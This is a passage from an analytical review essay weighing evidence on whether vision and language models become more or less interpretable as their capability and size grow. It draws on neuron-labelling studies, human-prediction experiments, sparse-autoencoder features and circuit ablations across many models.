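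He thinks the old network's later layers were hard to interpret because its design made them "overflow". DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, lists the residual connection as one of the improvements in the newer network. A residual connection carries a layer's input around the layer and adds it to the output. Without one, each layer has to pass on everything that later layers might need, as well as doing its own work. The report describes the newer network as a ConvNeXt, which differs from InceptionV1 in other ways too, so residual connections may not fully explain the improvement.

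Cammarata's tools had improved as well, which could have made any network look clearer. But when he retrained the original design, its deep layers were still messy, so better tools probably don't explain the whole difference.

*Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* summarises an earlier experiment on language models, in which Anthropic's researchers changed the function that neurons apply to their inputs. The share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation rose from 35% to 60%, with no loss of performance. But the change may have made some features harder to find, so a higher share of readable neurons doesn't guarantee that the whole network is easier to understand.

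#### Coarse concepts instead of confused ones

Across Cammarata's 300-fold range of network sizes, neurons in the smaller networks represented broader concepts but stayed readable. If limited capacity produces confused concepts, those neurons should have been less coherent.

Another Chinese report, 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes a much more severe restriction he tried on a single layer of InceptionV1. He cut the layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network again from scratch. The layer has no residual connection, so all information had to pass through it. He found all ten neurons readable, although they should have responded to mixtures of features if a network short of neurons packs unrelated features together. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten separate detectors for curves at different angles, and two others covered circular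 shapes.

These results support Olah's idea that a network without room for a precise concept uses a cruder one, but they contradict his idea that the cruder concept is tangled. In the octagon example, a model short of capacity would draw a larger, simpler shape instead of adding awkward lines.

Researchers may have misread some neurons that seemed confused. The InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars also responds to fox faces, flames and jets of water, and rounded shapes suppress it. Cammarata concludes that it detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. He also thinks that a group of supposed dog neurons detects symmetrical objects facing the camera. The earlier method of generating images to excite a neuron tended to produce dogs because the training data contained so many of them. Shone and Dunlap found a similar case in a language model, where one neuron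 is involved in two unrelated facts, about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both, the neuron adds the word "John".

None of this rules out a rise in interpretability as models get stronger. The architectural improvements were designed to help deep layers learn, and 雷峰网 reports that Cammarata told a reader that better-performing models are easier to interpret. If so, interpretability could rise with accuracy but not with size. Better design would explain that rise without the need for a valley of confused concepts.

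#### How far to trust the result

The findings depend on what counts as a readable neuron, and Cammarata's standard allows generous interpretations. He says neurons acquire extra meanings through "recursive generalisation", extending from one concept to a neighbouring one and then to the next. 雷峰网 gives the example of a neuron that begins with yellow rapeseed flowers, extends to other yellow things and to round ones, then to dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. A chain of that length could connect almost any two objects. Unless someone specifies in advance which links are allowed, it is hard to say what a truly confused neuron would look like.

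A stricter test is to write down an explanation and then check whether it predicts the neuron's response to new inputs, as Cammarata's team did with a sample of language-model neurons. The same test on the ten-neuron layer would show whether "curves and rings" is an accurate description or a generous one. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

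Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it sells interpretability, and customers have more reason to pay for it if networks are easy to understand. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But Cammarata is retracting a finding that helped build his reputation, and he has put the retrained network online, where anyone can browse its neurons and disagree with his labels.

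The retrained networks also don't include the kind of model that Olah found hardest to interpret. They are all convolutional networks trained on photographs, whereas his "very hard" model was a digit classifier with one hidden layer, in which every neuron takes every pixel as input. That network is small enough to train on a laptop in minutes, so researchers could vary the number of hidden neurons and the number of training images separately to see which makes the neurons readable.

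## Whether stronger vision models are easier to interpret

Olah judged InceptionV1 easier to read than AlexNet after looking at the neurons of both. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) ranked models using a score that did not depend on who was looking, and its ranking agreed with his. Later studies tested people directly on newer models, and most found no rise in interpretability.

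### Matching neurons to a list of concepts

Bau and colleagues assembled a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and parts of objects. Most labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears. For each neuron, the researchers found the image regions that produced the strongest 0.5% of its activations, and compared them with the pixels labelled for each concept:

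overlap = pixels in both regions ÷ pixels in at least one of them

A neuron counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the overlap exceeds 0.04. This is a low threshold, since a neuron's region and a labelled region of 1,000 pixels each need to share only 77 pixels. The interpretability of a layer is the number of different concepts its neurons detect.

By this count ResNet-152 came first, followed by VGG-16, InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) and AlexNet. ResNet-152 was also the most accurate of the four and AlexNet the least. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, added a fifth design, DenseNet, and reported that the order of the networks stayed stable when they changed the 0.04 threshold.

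Wide layers have an advantage in this count, because each extra neuron is another chance to match a new concept. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 neurons, while ResNet-152's has 2,048. Width does not explain the whole ranking, though, since VGG-16's last convolutional layer matched more concepts than InceptionV1's with half as many neurons.

Another experiment by Bau and colleagues shows that accuracy alone does not determine the score. They replaced the output of each of the 256 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with a random weighted mixture of all 256 outputs. They chose mixtures that the next layer could undo exactly, so the network could make the same predictions as before. The number of detected concepts fell by 80%.

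The method's main weakness is its fixed list, because a neuron that detects something people would recognise at once scores badly if the list has no word for it. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, found such cases in a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. Network Dissection labelled one neuron "bullring", but it responds to sports fields in general. Another responds to vertical rails, which the list lacks, so its best description was a cradle, a bus or a fire escape. Mu and Andreas let descriptions combine up to ten listed concepts with "and", "or" and "not", and the average overlap rose from 0.059 to 0.099. They inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

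This limitation matters most for the falling side of the curve. A clear concept that people lack would not appear in any list of human words, so it would score as badly as an incoherent mixture. If Network Dissection scores fell, researchers could not tell from them whether the model's concepts had become alien or confused.

Mu and Andreas also tested whether a single network is right more often when its more readable neurons are active. In the image network, the better a neuron's description fitted, the more often the network was right when that neuron was active, though the correlation was weak (0.31). In a small language network that judged whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60. The easily described neurons there followed shortcuts, such as firing when the second sentence mentions sleeping. A readability score doesn't distinguish such shortcuts from real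 concepts.

### Asking people to predict a neuron's response

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested people instead of using the list. They showed crowd workers nine images that strongly activate a neuron and nine that activate it least. The workers then had to pick which of two new images activates the neuron more, so guessing would score 50%. A worker can pass this test without being able to name what the neuron detects.

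The researchers chose 84 neurons at random from each of nine models and showed each neuron to 30 people. The models ranged in size from 6.8 million parameters (InceptionV1) to 89 million (ConvNeXt-B), and their training sets ranged from about a million images to 400 million.

The workers scored about 80% on every model, although the models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from roughly 60% to 85%. Most differences between models were not statistically significant. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, which was almost a decade old, and the workers scored slightly lower on the most recent designs. When they saw artificial images generated to excite the neuron instead of photographs, their scores appeared to fall as the models' accuracy rose.

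A score of 80% also overstates what the workers understood, because the two new images came from the extreme ends of the neuron's range. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models with less extreme images, starting around the 99th percentile of activation, scores dropped sharply. The workers had learned what activates a neuron most, but this helped them little in predicting its ordinary behaviour.

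#### A flaw in the test

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that people could pass the test by elimination. If all the weakly activating images show corn, a worker can reject the new image that shows corn and choose the other without knowing what the neuron detects.

To measure the effect, they reran the test on two of the nine models and replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the neuron's range, which carry almost no information. Scores should have fallen to 50%. They fell to 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer called ViT-B/32. (A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words.)

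In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Measured from the new baselines, ResNet-50 is 23 points up and ViT-B/32 is 26 to 27 points up, so the order reverses. The reversal depends on subtracting the baseline, however. Another common correction for guessing divides each gain by the gain that was possible:

- ResNet-50: (83 − 60) ÷ (100 − 60) ≈ 0.58
- ViT-B/32: (80 − 53.6) ÷ (100 − 53.6) ≈ 0.57

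With that correction, the two models tie. Either way, the original three-point lead isn't reliable evidence of which model is clearer. The other seven models have no measured baseline, and the two measured baselines differ by more than six points, which is larger than many of the gaps between models in the 2023 results. Those results could therefore mask a modest effect of scale in either direction.

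#### The same test without people

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that paying people to test every neuron in InceptionV1 would cost about $25,000. *Measuring per-unit interpretability at scale without humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced human judgments with a computed measure of how similar images look. The measure agreed well with the earlier human scores and made it possible to test more than 70 million neurons in 835 models. More accurate models tended to have less interpretable neurons.

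That is the broadest evidence against a continuing rise in interpretability, but it does not show that the concepts became alien. According to Colin and colleagues, the differences between models came mainly from a minority of very unclear neurons, which the 2024 work links to superposition. If so, stronger models' concepts may be just as clear but share neurons more often. The computed score imitates the old human test, so it may share that test's weakness to elimination.

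### Six vision transformers

Colin and colleagues designed a replacement to avoid both problems. They studied features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons, to reduce the effect of shared neurons, and used tasks that can't be solved by eliminating a wrong answer.

The study compared six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B are supervised models, which learn from images that people have labelled. The other four are foundation models, which are trained for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learn from images paired with text. ViT-S is smaller than the other five, which are all in the same size class.

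The researchers took 559 ImageNet photographs and chose the three features that mattered most to each model's classification of each one. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. For each feature, participants saw an artificial image that excites it, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps of where it is active in those photographs. They then did one of two tasks:

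1. In the "where" task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. A click on a spot with average activation scores 50, and a click on the strongest spot scores 100.
2. In the "what" task, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A separate model scored how well each description fitted the feature's images, with chance at 0.19 and observed scores between 0.13 and 0.35. The researchers also measured how closely different people's descriptions agreed.

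About 440 people took part, and 377 passed the quality checks, leaving roughly 13,400 responses.

| Model | Learned from | Where | What: fit | What: agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
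| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The foundation models had the highest ImageNet accuracy, but every one of them scored below ViT-B on all three measures of understanding. However, in the only comparison of model sizes, the larger model, ViT-B, scored higher than ViT-S on two of the three measures.

People judged their own understanding poorly. They felt most confident about DINOv2's features, yet they did worst on those features in the "where" task and agreed least about what the features were. This is a reason to be cautious about Olah's and Cammarata's judgements too.

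The size of the gap depends partly on how the researchers draw the heatmaps. When they rescored the same clicks with a second heatmap method, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over the best foundation model shrank from about 6 points to 1.4, and ViT-S dropped below both DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 and SigLIP stayed well behind. The quality of the sparse autoencoders is a less likely explanation for the gap, because SigLIP's autoencoder reconstructed activations the most accurately, yet SigLIP's features still scored badly.

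#### What predicted the scores

Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are unrelated, but their results are equally compatible with a fairly strong decline in interpretability as capability rises. Across the six models, ImageNet accuracy had correlations of −0.48, −0.60 and −0.48 with the three measures. The correlations ran from −0.54 to −0.77 for performance at dividing images into labelled regions, and were close to zero for grouping patches that belong to the same object. None was statistically significant, but with only six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 to reach significance.

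Locality predicted the scores much better, with correlations of 0.91, 0.99 and 0.82 with the three measures. A feature is local if its activation is concentrated in a small part of the image, such as a wheel or a patch of fur. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, and it scored almost nine points above DINOv2 in the "where" task. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar link in 2023 and found nothing reliable, but they compared individual neurons rather than the average features of whole models. Colin and colleagues tried many possible predictors on the same six models, so one or two strong correlations could be due to chance.

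Models that agreed with people about broad categories also tended to have more interpretable features. These models, for example, treat a buffalo and a spider as more alike than either is to grass. The correlations were about 0.85 on one set of human judgements, but weaker and not significant on another. Agreement about fine distinctions, such as those between butterfly species, made no clear difference. These results give some support to Olah's link between interpretability and human-like concepts, but none to the idea that making models stronger gives them such concepts.

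Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have developed superhuman features, which are useful for the task but hard for people to understand. That would place these models on the falling side of the inverted U. But ViT-B could have had an advantage on this test regardless of how capable it is. Supervised training rewards a model for separating categories that people have already named, and the researchers selected features that helped to sort ImageNet photographs into such categories. The superhuman explanation also fits DINOv3 poorly, because DINOv3 is among the most capable of the six models and is more interpretable than its predecessor.

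### Results that favour larger networks

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, found something closer to the rise in interpretability that Olah hypothesized. They collected the image patches that most activate each neuron and used a foundation model to measure how similar the patches are in meaning, which they call the neuron's "clarity". A neuron whose patches all show flamingo feathers has higher clarity than one whose patches show feathers and sunsets.

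Among convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, the smaller and less accurate ones usually scored worse. Dreyer and colleagues think that narrow networks such as ResNet-18 have too few neurons, so each has to represent several concepts. A ResNet-50 trained more extensively also had clearer neurons than the standard version.

Vision transformers scored lower than ResNets despite being newer. The researchers attribute this to a design choice rather than to the transformers' strength. ResNet neurons replace negative results with zero, which helps tie a strong activation to one pattern, while vision transformers often use functions that make it easier to mix several signals. The comparison is also less reliable than the one among convolutional networks, because the studies that checked the computed scores against human judgement used only ResNets. Those studies involved more than 218 people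 and found correlations above 0.74.

Dreyer and colleagues also tested causes more directly, with controlled experiments on small networks. ResNet-50's clarity was 29.8% when they trained it to separate animals from objects, and 44.3% when they trained it to recognise the individual classes in the same images. Clarity also rose in three other networks, but by less. A harder task can therefore produce clearer neurons without any change in the network's size, which may explain part of the improvement Olah saw between digits and ImageNet. However, neurons in three of the four networks also became more polysemantic.

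Longer training raised clarity in the full ImageNet models but lowered it on a small subset of ImageNet, where ResNet-34's clarity fell from 45.7% to 43.3% over 400 epochs (passes through the data). Dreyer and colleagues suspect overfitting. Adding a penalty on neuron activity had a far larger effect, raising the same network's clarity from 45.0% to 60.2%. Training choices can evidently change interpretability a lot even when model size stays fixed.

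#### Heatmaps of whole predictions

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model's prediction. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, checked whether these highlights fell inside regions that people had marked as relevant, such as an infected area of a lung. They tested 11 models on three sets of images, using five kinds of saliency map and two scores.

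In 90 comparisons within model families, the largest model did best in 11, smaller models matched or beat it in 31, and 48 showed no significant difference. Most differences were tiny.

This is weak evidence about Olah's curve, for two reasons. First, a saliency map shows which parts of an image a model relies on, but not which concepts it uses. A model that relies on a ruler beside a skin lesion would fail the test, even though an inspector might easily understand the neuron that detects rulers. Second, the models differed much more in size than in strength. On two of the three image sets, nearly all scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on a measure where 1 is perfect. On the third, the larger vision transformer did slightly worse than the smaller one.

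### Whether a flat line rules out a hump

A correlation measures whether one quantity tends to rise or fall as another rises, so it can completely miss an inverted U. Suppose seven models have strengths of 1 to 7 and interpretability scores of 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Strength determines every score, but the correlation is zero. A sample of models centred on the peak of Olah's curve would give the same result.

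The human studies did not test a wide enough range of models to show whether interpretability rises and then falls. The oldest and smallest model in the 2023 study was InceptionV1, the last in Olah's series of increasingly readable networks, so the study would have missed the rise he described. Colin and colleagues tested six fairly modern transformers, five of them in one size class. The two studies that included weaker or smaller ImageNet networks, Network Dissection and SemanticLens, found that those networks scored lower. None of these studies tested the digit classifier that Olah found hardest to interpret.

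The rise from AlexNet to the ResNets and the fall from there to transformers and foundation models may not form one curve, because the two were measured with different scores and the apparent peak coincides with the move from convolutions to transformers. Colin and colleagues compared only transformers and still found that the foundation models did worse, but the models also differed in how they were trained. None of the studies establishes that interpretability starts to fall at human-level skill.

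A rough power calculation shows how many models a proper test would need. Researchers would fit a straight line to the scores, then ask whether adding a bend improves the fit. To have an 80% chance of detecting the bend at the usual 5% threshold, they would need:

- about 15 models, if the bend explains half of the variation left by the straight line;
- about 30 models, if it explains a quarter;
- nearly 80 models, if it explains a tenth.

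With nine models, the bend would have to explain about 70% of that variation. All these figures apply only if the models lie on both sides of the peak and differ in little besides strength. The 835 models in the automated study are more than enough by this standard, but they differ in many ways besides strength. The falling trend could also be either a steady decline or the right-hand side of an inverted U.

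A cleaner experiment would train about thirty models of one design, ranging from far below human accuracy to above it, and give people the same recognition test as the models. Participants could then do the "where" task on every model's features. Colin and colleagues paid each participant $2.95, or about $1,300 in total for six models. At that rate, paying participants for thirty models would cost about $6,500, excluding training costs.

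## Whether larger language models are easier to interpret

Language allows a test for crisp concepts that photographs do not, because a sentence and its translation share a meaning but few tokens. A model with a clear concept of cheese should represent it in much the same way in English and in French. *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* uses this example, guessing that GPT-2 was too small to grasp that "cheese" and "fromage" mean the same thing and expecting that a bigger model would.

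### One concept in several languages

Anthropic's researchers ran a similar test in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced which features led to each answer. In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites triggered features for largeness. Other features tracked the language and selected the right word. Of 27 features that the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified circuit diagrams.

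The researchers then checked that these shared features caused the answers. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt it was answering. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, also from an English prompt, it gave opposites of "hot" in each language. The synonym swap worked only when the researchers set the new features to about four times their natural strength, so the diagrams probably leave out part of the mechanism.

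To see whether sharing grows with size, they took paragraphs on many topics, along with translations, and recorded every feature active anywhere in each version. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one, the same kind of overlap that Bau and colleagues measured for pixels. They used unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages as a baseline. Features in the first and last layers mostly belonged to one language, while those in the middle layers were more widely shared. Haiku's features overlapped more between languages than a smaller model's did, and the difference was especially large between Chinese and the two European languages, which use a different script. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that, overall, Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that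 the smaller model does.

So the forum author's guess looks right, and this is the clearest sign in language models of the rise that Olah described. However, the evidence comes from two models, the smaller of which is unnamed, and they may have been trained on different amounts of French and Chinese. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tested the effect of the language mix by retraining models with different proportions of English. Shared representations formed even when no language dominated, although the mix did influence them. English is still something of a default in Haiku, since its features for largeness push more strongly towards English words than towards French or Chinese ones.

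A shared feature also leaves researchers with fewer parts to study, because they examine one concept of largeness instead of three. This does not make the whole model easy to understand. Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words, and their method captured only a fraction of the model's computation.

### Automated explanations in 2023

Two years earlier, individual neurons in language models had seemed close to hopeless. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the inspector's job to GPT-4, which tried to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university course notes, describe the procedure:

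1. The researchers ran 50,000 passages through GPT-2 XL and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated the neuron most. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of a text.
3. The neuron's score was the correlation between the predicted and the real activations, so 1 would be perfect and 0 useless.

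OpenAI reported in its summary of the work that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about 0.3%, scored 0.8 or higher. Cammarata, who started the project, now says that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the explanations that had earned the highest confidence, and little evidence that the neurons had the causal role described in those explanations.

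Part of the trouble may have been studying neurons one at a time. In layer 10, the average neuron scored 0.147. When Bills and colleagues searched the same layer for combinations of neurons that GPT-4 could explain, the average rose to 0.718. The layer evidently held information that GPT-4 could describe, but in combinations of neurons rather than single ones.

Bills and colleagues also applied the same method to models of different sizes, which few others have done. Scores fell steeply as models grew. OpenAI suggested that later layers might be harder to explain, and within GPT-2 XL the scores did fall with depth. Taken at face value, the drop in scores with model size supports Nanda's view that large language models are harder to interpret than tiny ones.

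But the score measures how well GPT-4 can summarise a neuron from a few passages, and GPT-4 can fail even when the concept is precise. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes, for example, a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that handles the addition of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. It is active on "36+59", but also in a table of astronomical observations, where a period of about 39 minutes starts at minute 6, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives the year of publication, 1995. Substituting a feature for adding two numbers that both end in 9 changed the model's prediction to 1998.

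Someone who saw only the passages might think this feature was an unrelated mix of astronomy and bibliography. If stronger models have more abstract concepts like this, scores based on a quick reading of examples could fall even as the concepts become more clearly defined.

#### A human rater

The other discouraging result of 2023 came from human ratings. In a study by Bricken and colleagues, one of the researchers rated neurons and sparse-autoencoder features from a one-layer language model without knowing which were which. The rater judged each explanation on criteria such as how specific it was and how well it matched the examples, and a total above 8 out of 14 meant that the neuron or feature was quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0 because the rater could not even form a guess about it, while the median feature scored 12.

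Features were also easier to interpret than neurons in an automated test, but the gap was smaller. Claude was given an explanation of a feature or neuron and had to decide which tokens that feature or neuron makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The features didn't account for the whole layer, since replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's approximation preserved 79% of what the layer contributes to the model's predictions.

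These results helped make sparse autoencoders the field's main tool, but features later came to seem somewhat less promising too. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how different teams mapped the same model and got different features. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might turn out to respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. That history is a reason to examine the next set of optimistic results carefully.

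### The reversal of late 2026

Cammarata now thinks language-model neurons are mostly interpretable. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, his team estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and the team did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

He warns against relying on these percentages, which depend on how the researcher counts. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, but counting its weaker activations adds other voyages and steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated but occurred just before the word "boat", which the team had missed because their tool used only the preceding text.

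Tigges and colleagues, from the same company, relied more on tests that a neuron can fail. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the mixture-of-experts model whose sparsity inneratom-ai later recalculated. They traced which earlier components activate each neuron and which later ones use its output, rather than asking whether the texts that activate it look alike. They then grouped activations with similar causes and effects into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for instance, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

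AI agents then ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to say whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was 95% accurate at telling such passages from random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's stronger activations token by token. Switching a neuron off makes the model's predictions worse, and the simulated values repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
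- A model wrote new texts designed to activate the neuron, some of which did so more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Even with 95% accuracy, most of the judge's flags can be wrong if a neuron rarely fires strongly. Suppose it does so in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, both when the neuron fires strongly and when it doesn't. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. The description would still be informative, but it would not be enough on its own to monitor a model.

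The 73% is harder to achieve because a description must correctly predict where the neuron fires and how strongly. It is also closer to what an auditor needs because it measures the effect on the model's behaviour. The third test shows that a description works beyond the examples it came from, although a text that just repeats a trigger word might pass.

Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what a neuron adds to the model's output, and seldom found two unrelated concepts at once. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still describes polysemantic neurons as widespread and a fundamental challenge, whereas Goodfire thinks the problem has mostly gone away. It uses several AI agents to explain neurons that a single short explanation fits badly. Some of this disagreement is about how to classify a neuron with two related functions. Cammarata considers it evidence of order, while a researcher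 who wants one label per neuron has to treat it as a failure.

### Better tools or better models

The models of 2026 are much stronger, but the researchers also changed nearly everything else, so the jump from under 2% to about 90% may not reflect the rising side of Olah's curve.

| Study | Model | Who explained the neurons | Activations examined | Main result for neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | GPT-4, from 20 passages | strongest, for the explanations | 0.3% score at least 0.8 |
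| Bricken and colleagues | one-layer model | one person | evenly spaced from weakest to strongest | median score 0 out of 14 |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Goodfire's team | mainly strong | about 90% of poles have one main job |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | AI agents running experiments | mainly strong | 95% detection, 73% of damage repaired |

The choice of activations seems a likely explanation. Bricken and colleagues sampled the whole range because many neurons that seem to have one meaning when they fire most strongly have several when they fire more weakly. Tigges and colleagues argue, in effect, that weak activations hardly matter. Removing the weakest 92.2% reduced accuracy only slightly, and they found that most of a neuron's influence comes from its top and bottom 3% of activations.

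This probably can't explain the whole gap. The 2023 rater's samples were evenly spaced by strength rather than by frequency. If a neuron rarely fires strongly, its 97th percentile may be a small fraction of its maximum. Most of the rater's samples would then have come from the range Tigges and colleagues consider important, yet the median neuron still scored 0.

Better tools probably account for part of the change. The agents of 2026 can form a hypothesis, write a text to test it and try again, while GPT-4 saw 20 passages once. OpenAI had already found that scores improved when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its explanations. Scores rose only slowly as the explainer model got larger, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that this gain levels off. How researchers measure circuits also matters. *Language Model Circuits Are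 Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a different attribution method and found that circuits made of neurons were as sparse as those made of autoencoder features.

The models' design could account for another part. In the 2023 project, training models with different activation functions raised the explanation scores, and Anthropic's *Softmax linear units* reported a similar improvement from the same kind of change. Neither gain required a larger model. Qwen's neurons also differ from GPT-2's, since each multiplies two signals instead of transforming one.

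A crossed experiment could separate these causes. If the agents of 2026 can explain most neurons in GPT-2 XL, which is freely available, the older tools were the main problem. If they fail there but succeed on Qwen, something about the newer models makes their neurons easier to explain, and comparing models of different sizes within one family could show whether size is responsible.

Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including the Chinese model Kimi K3, but leaves the details to a companion paper. If these results hold, the neurons of a model at least 30 times the size of Qwen3-32B are about as legible as Qwen's. Neurons would then not become easier to interpret over this range or show signs of alien concepts, but the total work of interpreting them would still grow because larger models use more neurons per token.

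### The choice of test text

testingthewaters objected in November 2026 that the difficulty of interpretation depends on the text researchers use. Their argument starts from the purpose of the field. People want to look inside models because models do unexpected things in unfamiliar situations, so explanations that work on familiar text prove little. They suggest a simple standard, that an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would.

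They wanted to know what was in Goodfire's collection of texts and listed kinds they would like to see tested, including jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and glitch tokens, which are odd strings that make models misbehave. They also suggested inventing a random process, showing the model a series of observations from it and asking for the next one. The model could not have seen the pattern in training, so it would have to work it out from the observations.

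The strongest evidence against this objection is the test in which a model wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than any natural text in the collection. The descriptions of those neurons therefore predicted something outside the data. But the texts contained more of what the neurons already respond to, and the objection concerns neurons that take on a new role in unusual contexts. An accuracy of 95% against random text would not reveal such a role either, because the unusual cases are too rare to affect the average.

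An older experiment counters a different version of the worry, that clear features merely reflect patterns in the text and reveal nothing about the model. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, which destroyed what it had learned, and ran the sparse autoencoder again. The autoencoder found features for single tokens, such as "file" or "nature", but the researchers could not make sense of the others. Training had therefore added structure that was not already in the text. The experiment does not show how that structure behaves on text unlike the training data.

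If the objection is right, a model's position on the inverted-U curve could depend on the kind of text it is processing. A model could be near the peak on ordinary prose and much harder to interpret on a jailbreak. Stronger models are also used for a wider range of tasks. Researchers who compare models of different sizes would need to report results for each kind of text separately.

### Circuits in six models

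*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares attention heads in models of different sizes from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In the standard design, which Pythia uses, each head has its own weights for selecting earlier tokens and the information to copy from them. In Qwen2.5, groups of heads share some of these weights. Developers adopted this design, called grouped-query attention, to save memory.

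Venkatesh switched off attention heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until a model had lost 80% of its performance on a task. The tasks were identifying who receives something in a sentence, continuing a repeated sequence (which induction heads do) and recalling facts such as the capital of France. The table gives the number of heads removed. The results for facts include only those that all three models in a family could recall.

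| Model | Total heads | Recipient | Repetition | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 5 | could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 336 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Circuits did not become consistently more or less concentrated with size in either family. Pythia's circuit for repetition spread out slightly as the model grew, while its circuit for facts first shrank and then grew. The direction of the trend could also change with the facts used for testing. When Venkatesh tested each Pythia model on all the facts it knew, the number of removals needed fell from 135 to 36 and then to 4. The difference between the families was more consistent. On every task in the table, each Qwen2.5 model needed fewer removals than any Pythia model that could do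 the task. Venkatesh concludes that attention design is a better predictor of a circuit's concentration than model size.

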